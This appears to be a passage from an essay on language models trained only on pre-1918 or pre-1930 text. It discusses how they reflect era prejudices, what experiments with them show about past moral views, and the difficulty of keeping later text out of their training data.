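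Newer projects train models on old text from the start. *Wieszcz-XIX*, a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, gives a direct example of a model absorbing an era's prejudice. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile caricature of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a demographic report but contradicted itself, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) acknowledges that this was one sample with a prompt that named the topic, and that a neutral prompt produced a birth notice. The test shows that the models resemble their sources. Those sources presumably also included writers who opposed antisemitism, and one sample can't show how often the models would express that opposition.

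The larger Talkie model was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict the moral verdicts of either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. One item was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Before the experiment, participants on average thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Those who predicted Talkie's verdicts then lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while those who predicted GPT-5.5's verdicts lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39.

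This experiment measured participants' opinions of the past but didn't test whether those opinions or Talkie's verdicts were right. Yakura and colleagues warn that the model can't establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions more generally that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them, and that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. Few of the people most harmed by slavery or child labour, for example, had the chance to publish a book.

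A more informative experiment would apply the coherence method of Alizadeh and colleagues to a model trained only on text from before organised abolitionism. If the most coherent answers condemned slavery although most of the writers accepted it, that would suggest the era's own principles and facts already counted against it. Such a result would show more than agreement with raters. It would be evidence that the writers were wrong by their own commitments, though a realist might not accept it as evidence of moral truth. If the answers defended slavery, the argument from coherent errors would look stronger.

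In practice, it is hard to keep later opinion out of the training text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that Talkie, whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, could correctly name the American president of 1936. They filtered their own 54 billion tokens more strictly, removing library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, and checked that later events were more surprising to the resulting model than earlier ones. In a test about slavery, a missed library stamp would hardly matter, but a modern editor's introduction to a slaveholder's letters could give the answer away. There is also much less text from before 1780 than from before 1913, so a model trained on the earlier text might be too weak to find a coherent answer.
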